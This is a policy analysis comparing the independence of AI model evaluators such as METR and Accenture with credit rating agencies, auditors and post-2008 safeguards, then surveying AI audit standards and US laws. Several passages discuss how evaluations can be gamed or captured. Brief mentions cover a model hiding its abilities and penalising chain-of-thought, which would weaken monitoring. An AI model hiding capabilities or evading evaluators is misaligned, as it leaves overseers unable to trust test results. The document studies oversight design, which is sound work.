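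Embedding evaluators inside the company should reduce capture through information the most, because they could use internal tools to look up a training record instead of asking someone to describe it. Fewer inputs would then be marked in the second step of the test. After its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review. An embedded team would be harder to fool, although Anthropic still decides what its internal systems record.

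Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may also come to see problems as those staff do. Kalkar and colleagues fear that embedding will make it normal to evaluate AI on the developers' terms and for the developers' purposes. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for access, but METR works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away.

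Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm, raises the older problem of evaluators being paid by the companies they evaluate. In September Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, to attack its newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. It says the money should come from a pooled fund or government, but that neither source exists yet.

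Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code among Anthropic's customers. Besides the evaluation fees, it therefore has an interest in Claude's reputation and in good terms for its own use of the product. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size could survive losing this contract, but a new evaluation practice inside it, with Anthropic as the founding client, would find that much harder.

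If Accenture counts as one of the new firms whose reports Anthropic signs off, Anthropic both pays for its own evaluation and approves the report. That would put Accenture in a weaker position than the rating agencies in one respect, because an issuer that disliked a rating could take its business elsewhere but had no right to approve the agency's published opinion.

### Where the comparison with rating agencies fails

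Unlike the rating agencies, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so a favourable verdict earns it nothing directly. Moody's and S&P earned more with each deal they rated, and an analyst who demanded more protection beneath a AAA tranche could lose the agency a fee that week.

The other difference is that METR's verdicts have no automatic legal effect. Regulations required some investors to act on ratings, but no law requires customers to stop using a model, or its developer to stop selling it, when METR finds a problem. Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028, but its law does not give METR's current reports that effect.

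This lack of legal force gives METR fewer reasons to give in than the rating agencies had, but also less bargaining power. A developer has less reason to corrupt a verdict that can't block a release or move billions of dollars. Issuers often needed a rating to sell their securities, so an agency could do them real harm by refusing to rate a bad deal. A developer can release a model without METR, so a threat by METR to walk away is much less effective.

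A critic can reply that dependence on access may replace dependence on fees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives this reply some support. In it, METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this influenced the pilot's design. Buck Shlegeris describes the report as deliberately very hard to use for comparing developers. He explains that an assessor might choose this because developers have more to lose by sharing private information if reports make comparison easy.

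The choice may well have been right, because the four competing companies that took part might have shared much less for a report that ranked them. But readers could not tell from the report which company posed the greatest risk, which many of them would have wanted to know. This could happen without METR softening any finding, because the need for cooperation affected which question it set out to answer. The test above would miss this kind of influence because it starts from a finished conclusion.

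Losing access to a developer could also reduce METR's income, even if that developer had never paid it, because donors may support METR partly for its ability to see what others can't. METR could still test released models and publish research, but it could no longer report on a model before its release or examine how the company uses AI internally.

In some respects, control over access gives a developer less leverage over an evaluator than fees gave issuers over rating agencies. A rating agency's revenue depended on thousands of deals, and few outsiders would have noticed if an issuer went to a competitor. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and Anthropic has announced that METR works in its offices. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report, journalists and officials would ask why.

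Anthropic gave METR more access after METR's critical review in May 2026, which also counts against the critic. But this is only one company's response, and the review accepted Anthropic's main conclusion. It doesn't show what would happen if a review found that one of Anthropic's models was too dangerous to release.

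## Which independence safeguards worked in finance?

METR can criticise Anthropic largely because Anthropic agreed to let it. After 2008, the United States regulated the independence of rating agencies rather than leaving it to such agreements. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, and the SEC wrote rules on checking loan data, sharing the data with rival agencies and limiting conflicts of interest. Company auditors already had stricter rules on evidence, partly because of Enron. There is good evidence that some of these safeguards work, but little more than a plausible argument for others.

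### Checking the loan data

SEC Rule 193, adopted in 2011, requires issuers of asset-backed securities (investments backed by loans or other debts) to review the underlying loans before a registered public offering. The review must give reasonable assurance that the prospectus describes the loans accurately. The issuer must also disclose what it found and which loans fell short of the stated lending criteria.

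This rule deals with the unchecked loan tape, but it lets the issuer, which wants to sell the securities, do the review itself and check a sample rather than every loan. It also doesn't cover private sales to large investors, which is how banks have sold most mortgage securities that lack a government guarantee since the crisis.

Two later rules, in force since June 2015, do apply to private sales if the security is rated. Under Rule 15Ga-2, an issuer or underwriter that hires an outside due diligence firm must publish the firm's findings at least five business days before the first sale. Under Rule 17g-10, the firm must certify to the rating agency what it reviewed, how, and what it found, and the agency publishes the certificate with its rating.

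If these rules had existed in 2006, investors could have read that Clayton initially flagged 28% of the loans it examined and that banks waived many of the objections. But neither rule requires anyone to hire a reviewer. An issuer that sells privately and commissions no outside review has nothing to publish. An issuer that commissions one still chooses and pays the firm, and can limit how many loans the firm examines.

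It is hard to tell how much these rules improved ratings. Outside firms have reviewed all or nearly all of the loans in many mortgage deals since the crisis, compared with Clayton's usual 10% to 20%. But investors and rating agencies also began to demand fuller reviews, and lenders tightened their standards, so better loans in these pools don't show that the rules worked.

The evidence is better for a related European measure. In 2013 the European Central Bank began requiring standardised data on every loan behind the asset-backed securities that banks offered it as collateral. *Enhancing Loan Quality through Transparency* (Ertan, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2017) found that loans made under this regime defaulted less often and caused smaller losses when they did. Banks apparently lent more carefully once outsiders could see the results. However, the study measured loan quality, not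 the accuracy of ratings, and the banks had a strong reason to comply because they wanted to borrow from the central bank.

Disclosure also offers limited protection against fraud. In 2025 Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) gave a AAA rating to the top tranche of securities from Tricolor, a subprime car lender that went bankrupt months later amid allegations of fraud. The *Financial Times* described the case in an article that Scope Ratings (2026), another rating agency, submitted to the EU's markets regulator. A well-protected tranche can survive the lender's failure, so the bankruptcy alone doesn't prove the rating was wrong.

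### Second opinions from rival agencies

The SEC also tried to make it easier for a second agency to contradict the first. Since 2010, Rule 17g-5 has required the arranger of a structured product to put everything it gives the hired agency on a password-protected website. Other registered agencies can use this information to produce their own ratings without an invitation from the arranger. An agency that accesses data on ten or more securities in a year must rate at least a tenth of them, which discourages it from collecting the data for other purposes.

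In principle, the rule ends the arranger's control over who sees the data, but SEC staff reported in December 2012 that agencies had seldom used the system to issue unsolicited ratings. An agency that finds that a AAA tranche deserves a BBB has to pay its analysts, earns no fee, and may annoy an arranger it hopes to have as a client. The rule removed the legal and practical obstacles to a second opinion but gave nobody a reason to produce one. A second agency would also have received the same unverified loan data, so it could have caught a bad model more easily than a false loan file.

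More competition can make ratings worse if the agencies compete for fees from the same issuers. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default.

Competition from an agency with a different source of income seems to have improved ratings. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, a small agency then paid by investors, began to cover it too. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, and it concerns ordinary companies whose accounts anyone could read. But it suggests that a second opinion helps if someone other than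 the issuer will pay for it.

### What auditors must check for themselves

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of listed US companies, has standards on when they may rely on material from the company they audit. These auditors therefore cannot say, as the rating agencies could, that they never agreed to audit anyone's data.

AS 1105, the standard on audit evidence, requires an auditor who uses information produced by the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over them. The auditor must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. The standard treats evidence from a knowledgeable outside source as more reliable than evidence only from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly.

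Accuracy and completeness need different tests. Suppose a company gives its auditor a list of customers who owe it money. To test accuracy, the auditor picks debts from the list and looks for the matching invoices and deliveries. This can expose an invented debt but not one left off the list. To test completeness, the auditor has to start outside the list, for example by picking deliveries from the warehouse records and checking that the resulting debts appear on it. Clayton's comparison of loan tapes with lenders' own files also left completeness untested.

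Under AS 2805, the auditor must obtain written statements from management on matters such as whether it has disclosed all known fraud, but these do not replace the procedures needed to support the auditor's opinion. If other evidence contradicts a statement, the auditor must investigate and consider whether management's other statements are reliable. If management refuses to sign, the auditor cannot give a clean opinion. Written statements are still useful because they may reveal a disagreement and because anyone who signs a false one can be held responsible.

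The PCAOB inspects audit firms to check that they follow these standards, and it reads the working papers of selected audits. Several studies have measured the effect of these inspections. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared non-US auditors of US-listed companies according to whether their countries allowed PCAOB inspections. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

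In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after the PCAOB began inspecting auditors, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

This is good evidence that inspecting auditors improves their work, even though the companies they audit still pay them. It is weaker evidence for AS 1105 and AS 2805 specifically, because inspectors enforce all the standards at once. Inspectors still found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These rates overstate the problem across all audits because the PCAOB mostly selects risky ones. An audit with too little evidence may also have reached the right opinion.

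An inspection also loses much of its value if the auditor knows in advance which audits will be inspected. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the regulator planned to inspect. It then reviewed the working papers for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

### Who pays for the rating?

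The best direct test of the issuer-pays model comes from the 1970s. Moody's began charging issuers for corporate bond ratings in 1970, but S&P charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers.

Write S and M for the average ratings from S&P and Moody's, on a scale where a higher number means a better rating. The effect of the switch is then

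(S after − M after) − (S before − M before)

Subtracting Moody's rating removes the effects of events that influenced both agencies' ratings, such as a recession. Before 1974, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's on average. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

The increase in S&P's ratings was concentrated in bonds from which it could expect higher fees and in lower-quality bonds, where a better rating is worth more to the issuer. This pattern fits a conflict of interest better than an innocent explanation, such as paying issuers giving S&P better information. The study's main limitation is that it rests on one switch by one agency, half a century ago.

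US rules still let issuers pay for their own ratings but limit a rating agency's dependence on any one client. Rule 17g-5 bars an agency from issuing a rating at the request of a client that provided 10% or more of its net revenue in the last financial year. The SEC reasoned that an agency could hardly remain impartial if losing one client would hurt its income that much.

In March 2026 the SEC (2026) refused to exempt Egan-Jones, which had expected an insurance company to exceed the limit by requesting an unusually large number of ratings. The SEC had granted exemptions before, including to KBRA, which wanted to start rating commercial mortgage securities in a market with few issuers. It considered Egan-Jones's position different because the firm already had a wide range of clients and had known about the rule since 2007. The SEC had also found in a 2022 settlement that Egan-Jones wilfully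 violated the rule, a finding the firm neither admitted nor denied.

The SEC says the prohibition is working as intended. The refusal shows that the limit can constrain agencies, but not that it makes ratings more accurate. The limit also doesn't address pressure from clients who all want the same thing. An agency with eleven clients that each provide about 9% of its revenue complies with the rule, even if all of them would leave after a harsh rating.

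Charging investors does not necessarily solve the problem either. Egan-Jones argues that its independence is assured because investors pay for most of its ratings, according to another Scope Ratings article. But insurers usually have to hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so they may want generous ratings as much as issuers do.

### Who chooses the checker?

A checker may also favour a client because the client can go elsewhere next time. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Democratic senator Al Franken that would have had a board, rather than the issuer, choose the rating agency that gave each new structured product its first rating. The issuer could still have paid for more ratings.

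The final Dodd-Frank Act weakened this to a study. Section 939F required the SEC to examine how an assignment system might work and to set one up if it judged one necessary or appropriate. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a round table, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC never created the system, so nobody knows how well it would have worked for credit ratings.

An experiment outside finance provides much stronger evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, much as issuers chose and paid rating agencies. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

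The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories, and randomly chose about half for the new system. It changed several things at once:

- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements;
- independent technical staff went back to repeat a random 20% of the readings;
- in the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

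Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit.

Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, which rules out the possibility that the new system simply attracted more honest people. The factories also reduced their pollution. The worst polluters cut the most, presumably because it had become harder to pay for a clean report.

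The repeat measurements made it risky for auditors to falsify readings. Each false reading had a 20% chance of being measured again, so an auditor who falsified ten had an 89% chance of having at least one checked.

The experiment can't fully separate the effects of its parts. Random assignment might have done little without the repeat measurements, and repeat measurements might have worked reasonably well even if factories had kept choosing their auditors. Chimney smoke is also easier to re-measure than credit risk. An inspector can return to a factory within weeks, whereas a good AAA rating and a bad one may look identical for years. But a rating also depends on facts that someone can check at once, such as whether a borrower has a second mortgage, and the Gujarat method could apply directly to those.

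### Did the agencies need stronger rules?

*Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel, 2020), a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, defends the issuer-pays model, arguing that two things keep its conflict of interest in check. Because issuers pay, the agencies can publish their ratings for free, which lets investors, journalists and academics scrutinise them. The agencies also need a good reputation, since issuers have no use for ratings that investors don't trust. Mandel adds that most buyers want ratings from several agencies, and cites a 2019 study in which investors demanded higher yields on bonds with inflated ratings.

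Mandel objects that the alternatives also have biases. An investor about to buy a bond wants a cautious rating, because that lowers the price, but an investor who already owns it wants the agency to delay a downgrade. Under random assignment, an agency would get the same amount of work however careful it was, and a government body would have to decide which agencies qualified. That body might punish an agency for downgrading the government's own debt.

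The objection about effort is sound if random assignment is the only safeguard. The Gujarat experiment addressed it by re-checking auditors' work and later paying them for accuracy. Mandel points out that paying for accuracy would be harder with credit ratings, because measuring their accuracy takes a whole credit cycle. But a central body could still test how carefully an agency had checked its data.

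Mandel also finds that, among the mortgage securities and CDOs that Moody's and S&P rated in 2006, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over the next ten years. The ratings therefore contained some information, but they may still have been inaccurate. For example, an agency might expect 0.1% of its AAA securities and 2% of its BBB securities to default, when the true rates are 10% and 40%. Its ranking would be correct, but investors who bought AAA securities for safety would face a hundred times the default risk the agency expected.

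Legal critics argue that the official safeguards hardly worked. *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) argues that regulators thwarted the 2010 Dodd-Frank reforms, which created an Office of Credit Ratings within the SEC to examine each agency every year. The examiners found numerous failures, many in mortgage ratings, but the SEC imposed little discipline. Its reports also didn't name the agencies responsible, so investors couldn't hold the failures against them. *Credit Rating Agencies* (Bradshaw, 2021), a law student's review of the office's reports up to January 2020, also calls the office ineffective.

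Rating agencies avoided a new liability because the market could not function without them, which supports Partnoy's case. Dodd-Frank removed an exemption that had protected the agencies from being sued as experts over ratings in a prospectus. In July 2010 they responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required prospectuses for public offerings of asset-backed securities to disclose certain ratings, so the market stalled. Within days, SEC staff said they would not enforce the disclosure requirement, and they later extended that position indefinitely.

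The threat of liability may not have improved ratings much. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that after the law passed, agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades were less informative to investors. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by rating more harshly, without becoming more accurate.

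Partnoy goes too far in claiming that ratings have little or no informational value, because Mandel's figures show that even the 2006 ratings ranked securities in roughly the right order. The SEC has also become stricter with at least one agency. In August 2026 it declined to let Egan-Jones rate asset-backed and government securities, though Egan-Jones (2026) notes that its existing registrations are unaffected. But Partnoy is more convincing than Mandel on the official safeguards. Mandel relies on annual examinations and internal controls without showing that they made ratings more accurate, and the study of S&P's switch to charging issuers suggests that reputation did not prevent inflated ratings.

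### The dispute over private credit ratings

Private credit, a market that has grown quickly since 2020, lacks both of the protections Mandel relies on. In this market, investment funds and insurers lend directly to companies instead of buying publicly traded bonds. The borrower or investor often obtains a private letter rating, which the agency shows only to its client and a few others. The SEC contrasts this with the commercial mortgage securities that KBRA rated under its exemption, for which agencies published their ratings and a deal usually had more than one.

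Life insurers held about $481 billion of privately rated assets at the end of 2025, or 12% of their rated credit portfolio, up from less than 2% in 2018. These figures come from *Rating Without Market Discipline*, a study by Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, as reported in The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*.

A change in insurance rules helped create the demand for lenient ratings. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li et al., 2026) examines a 2021 reform of how much capital US life insurers must hold. Before the reform, bonds rated AAA and A− both carried a capital charge of 0.39% of the bond's value. Afterwards, the charges were 0.16% and 1.02%. Getting an A− bond rated AAA had previously made no difference to the charge, but on a $100 million bond it now reduces the charge by $860,000. The reform was meant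 to make the rules reflect risk more closely, and on paper it did, but it also made a lenient rating more valuable.

Gschossmann and colleagues found that the insurers most affected by the reform moved furthest into privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital. Among bonds from the same issuer in the same quarter, privately rated ones had capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower than publicly rated ones, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the bonds' terms. Adjusting for the inflated private ratings removed about half of the apparent fall in the riskiness of insurers' portfolios after the reform.

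The Columbia researchers looked at losses instead and found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade. That difference corresponds to a rating two to three notches too high. A notch is one step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB−. Loss rates were below 1% in both groups, but these were fairly good years for borrowers.

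The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which sets standards for US state insurance regulators, had earlier reached a similar figure from weaker evidence. It compared its staff's assessments of 109 securities with the private ratings they later received. The private rating was higher in 80% of cases and lower in 4%. This comparison can't show that private ratings are inflated in general, because an insurer has little reason to pay for a new rating unless it expects a better one. KBRA called the study "statistically unsound", and the NAIC withdrew it for further editing in May 2025. The NAIC had not published a new version by June 2026, according to The Royal Gazette.

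KBRA has objected to the Columbia study too. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), who work for the agency, point out that the study counts accounting impairments rather than defaults, and treats a one-dollar impairment the same as one of several million dollars. The data do not show which agency gave each rating, so a careful agency may be partly blamed for a lax agency's ratings. The strongest results also come from bonds below investment grade, which make up only about 10% of the privately rated portfolio.

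These are fair criticisms, although KBRA has an obvious interest in making them. Its claim that the financial effect is trivial is less convincing. Cox and colleagues get roughly 0.5% by dividing the extra capital that insurers would need, about $4 billion, by the $753 billion they already have. But in the same report, the industry's ratio of actual to required capital falls from 868% to 830% after the adjustment, which implies that *required* capital would rise by about 4.6%. That would not threaten the industry as a whole, but it could matter to an insurer with little capital to spare and many private ratings.

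Absolute Strategy Research, a research firm quoted in the articles from Scope Ratings, produced a much higher estimate. It calculated that insurers would need an extra $30 billion to $35 billion if private ratings matched the NAIC's own assessments. The two estimates show little agreement on the size of the problem.

*Market Knows Best* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, estimates that privately rated bonds carry extra risk worth about three notches, but attributes a substantial part of it to the bonds being harder to sell. A credit rating is supposed to measure the risk of default, so an agency that ignores this liquidity risk hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Liquidity explains the high yields on these bonds better than it explains the losses in the Columbia study. Together, the studies make some ratings inflation likely but leave its size uncertain.

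The dispute also shows that some of the old dependencies remain. Most of the loan-data rules written after 2008 cover structured products, not private loans to single companies. Some agencies also have very few analysts for their workload. The *Financial Times* reported that Egan-Jones issued more than 3,600 ratings in 2024 with about 20 analysts, which is about 1.4 working days per rating if each analyst works 250 days a year. Egan-Jones replies that many of these were updates or subscription ratings that need less time, and that its analysts have more than 13 days on average to rate a new deal. Those 13 days may not be full-time work, however, since an analyst can work on several deals at once.

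Insurance regulators still rely on rating agencies more than they check them. The NAIC converts ratings into capital charges using a table that maps each agency's scale to the NAIC's own, and each agency supplies its part of the table. NAIC (2026) describes this as "blind reliance" because the NAIC has no process for checking whether the mappings are reasonable. More than 152,000 securities depended on agency ratings in 2024.

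The NAIC has proposed comparing agencies' ratings with one another and with market prices, then testing the areas that look risky in more detail. The NAIC would not judge whether any single rating was correct, and it would provisionally accept the existing agencies for 36 months. The responsible working group sent the proposal back for revision in August 2026 (NAIC 2026 minutes).

A separate amendment, passed in 2024, lets the NAIC's staff challenge individual ratings. It was due to take effect in January 2026, but KBRA reported a delay. In September 2026 the NAIC nevertheless cited its ability to challenge private ratings in defending state regulation to Senator Elizabeth Warren, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026). This power could be a valuable safeguard, but there is no evidence yet of how often the staff will use it or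 whether they will resist pressure from rating agencies and insurers.

British regulators put more of the burden on the insurer. One Scope Ratings article quotes a Bank of England official as saying that insurers may use private ratings to inform their own assessments but not to replace them. If an asset has no public rating, the insurer must produce an internal one and show that a recognised agency could reasonably have given the same grade. This keeps insurers from relying mechanically on private ratings, though they still have an interest in a favourable result.

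### Ranking the safeguards

The ranking below is a judgement of how well the evidence isolates each safeguard's benefit, not of how large that benefit might be.

| Rank | Safeguard | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random assignment, central payment and re-checks, used together | A randomised experiment with 473 factories | Pollution is easier to re-measure than credit risk |
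| 2 | Outside inspection of the checkers | Studies of auditors with and without PCAOB inspections | The effect of each evidence standard is unknown |
| 3 | Ending payment by the issuer | S&P's switch in 1974 | One agency switched once, and investors may also want high ratings |
| 4 | Publishing loan data and ratings | Better loans under the European Central Bank's rule, and signs of inflation in private ratings | Public and private assets differ in other ways |
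| 5 | Issuer reviews and disclosure of outside due diligence | Fuller reviews of loans since the crisis | Lending standards improved at the same time |
| 6 | A limit on revenue from one client | The SEC's reasoning and its refusal to exempt Egan-Jones | No measured effect on ratings |
| 7 | Giving rival agencies the issuer's data | Agencies seldom used it to issue ratings | Rivals earn nothing for the work |

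Issuer reviews and outside due diligence rank fifth because so much else changed after the crisis. They may well deserve a higher place, since they deal most directly with the false loan data that agencies accepted before 2008. The data-sharing rule ranks last because the available evidence suggests it achieved little.

In the top two safeguards, someone repeats or reviews part of the checker's work, and the company being examined doesn't choose which part. Before giving a rating, a rating agency could draw its own random sample of loan files and have an independent firm compare them with outside records. This would add the same feature without changing who pays the agency.

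## Which of these safeguards does AI evaluation have?

No US law yet requires the developer of an advanced AI model to hire an outside auditor, and no regulator inspects the work of the organisations that test such models. But developers, evaluators and governments have published voluntary standards, and in 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditing that will take effect over the next few years. The standards cover evidence and access in some detail, while the laws mainly cover who may act as an auditor and let the developer choose one.

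### What the voluntary standards ask for

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 in 2025 as a set of minimum conditions for third-party evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency. Kalkar and colleagues recommend the AEF-1 rule that people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate relative directly own part of it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) quotes the AEF-1 rule on access, which calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated".

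This makes the access an evaluator needs depend on the claim it makes. An evaluator that counts how many programs a model can repair needs little more than the model itself, while one that concludes the model isn't hiding its abilities also needs to know how the developer trained it. But the evaluator and the developer still have to agree on what counts as "sufficient".

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, deal more directly with reliance. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rise as the auditor takes less on trust:

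- At AAL-1, the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company.
- At AAL-3, the auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted.
- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the result.

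Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the top two levels impossible for now, for technical and organisational reasons. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, fits AAL-1. METR's eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic probably came closer to AAL-2.

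Even an AAL-2 audit could therefore miss a serious deception, and a label would at least warn readers of this. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. For example, a finding that relies on a model's chain of thought would lapse if the developer began to penalise the model for what it writes there.

Where information is too sensitive to share, they suggest that an AI model could summarise it for the auditor. This would be safer if the auditor chose the model, wrote its instructions and could read a random sample of the originals.

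The Frontier Model Forum's report describes its member companies' practices but does not set a standard. According to the Forum, confirming a developer's claims can mean rerunning a test, reviewing its design, or reviewing the argument from the results to a conclusion about safety.

The Forum acknowledges that reviewing a test's design cannot catch mistakes in carrying it out, and that documents describe how safeguards are meant to work, which may differ from how they do work. An evaluator therefore has to rerun a test to find out whether its reported score is wrong. According to the Forum, evaluators usually repeat only tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This saves effort, but it can miss the largest errors. If a faulty setup gives a dangerous model a score far below the threshold, the result may look unremarkable, and nobody will repeat the test.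 Repeating a few randomly chosen tests as well would give the evaluator a chance of finding such a case.

Governments have concentrated on measurement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. The document advises evaluators to compare a model grader's scores with human judgements on a representative sample. It also advises them to keep the questions they use to improve their prompts separate from those they use for the final score. Otherwise, an evaluator who tries 20 prompts and reports the best score will count some luck as ability.

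The Network also recommends checking that early results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. This helps evaluators discover when a provider is serving a degraded version of the model. But an evaluator who looks for mistakes only when the scores disagree will tend to agree with the developer, much as Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey could correct mistakes on only one side. Looking equally hard for mistakes when the scores agree would remove this bias.

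The document covers only automatically graded tests, mostly of capabilities. It excludes tests of AI agents, safeguards and how a model tends to behave, although the Network considers much of the advice relevant to agents too. This scope excludes most of the work that METR and the UK's AI Security Institute do on dangerous models.

### What the law requires

The table shows the position in December 2026.

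| Law or agreement | Must a developer have an audit? | Who chooses and pays the auditor? | Must the auditor check the developer's material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, if it is a large frontier developer | The developer hires the auditor and presumably pays | The auditor must audit compliance, and the law sets rules on access |
| California SB 813 | No | The client hires the auditor and may pay market rates | This depends on criteria that the state has until 2028 to write |
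| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | The client hires the auditor and may pay a reasonable fee | There is no express duty, but the auditor must report gaps in the evidence |
| EU Code of Practice | Only companies that sign it make commitments on external evaluation | The developer arranges the evaluation | The developer must give "appropriate" access |
| FRONTIER Act (a federal bill) | Yes, if it is large, with a second assessment if it is very large | The developer hires both and may pay the annual auditor | The auditor checks compliance, and the second assessor can see unredacted records |
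| White House accord | Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026 | The companies hire them | The first standards are not due until January 2027 |

Illinois has gone furthest by requiring audits in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on July 6, 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect a year after the rest of the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the audits with earlier laws, under which regulators relied on documents and compliance reports from developers. The Act also sets rules on what auditors can see and what becomes public, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Auditors in Illinois should therefore have legal backing that METR lacks.

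Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors under the Illinois law must be "financially independent" of frontier companies. Since the developer hires the auditor, the requirement presumably rules out shareholdings and other business ties but not the audit fee.

California's SB 813 creates a category of auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a state agency will designate. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company may pay the IVO that assesses it, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This prevents a developer from paying directly for a favourable result, but not from hiring a more lenient IVO next time, as an issuer could with a rating agency.

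The law also gives developers a reason to want a lenient audit, since a critical one would be of little use in their legal defence. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit under one of the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Connecticut's pilot scheme offers approved companies a similar advantage, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

AB 1405, a companion law, regulates anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law. A capability test like METR's would probably not count as such an audit. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor cannot:

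- examine a system or process that it helped to design or operate;
- assign someone who worked on the subject of the audit for the client in the past 12 months;
- let its staff negotiate for a job with the client during the audit.

The rule in AB 1405 most relevant to reliance on developers requires the auditor's report to describe any material gaps in its evidence or access. This resembles METR's practice of publishing its assumptions. However, the auditor must give the report only to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it, so customers and officials may never learn about the gaps. The law also doesn't stop an auditor from running all its tests in the client's software.

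The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further than the state laws. It would require an annual audit of any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The auditor would check whether the developer had complied with its own safety framework. A lax framework would be easy to satisfy, as lax lending guidelines were in Clayton's reviews, so the bill would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

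Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether their precautions were adequate and could examine unredacted records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give IVOs a reason not to be lenient, although someone would have to discover the failure before an IVO lost its licence.

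According to Kalkar and colleagues, an earlier draft from the same sponsors would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Such a rule would prevent people who relied on a careless assessment from suing for negligence, a claim the Australian councils won against S&P over its rating of the Rembrandt notes.

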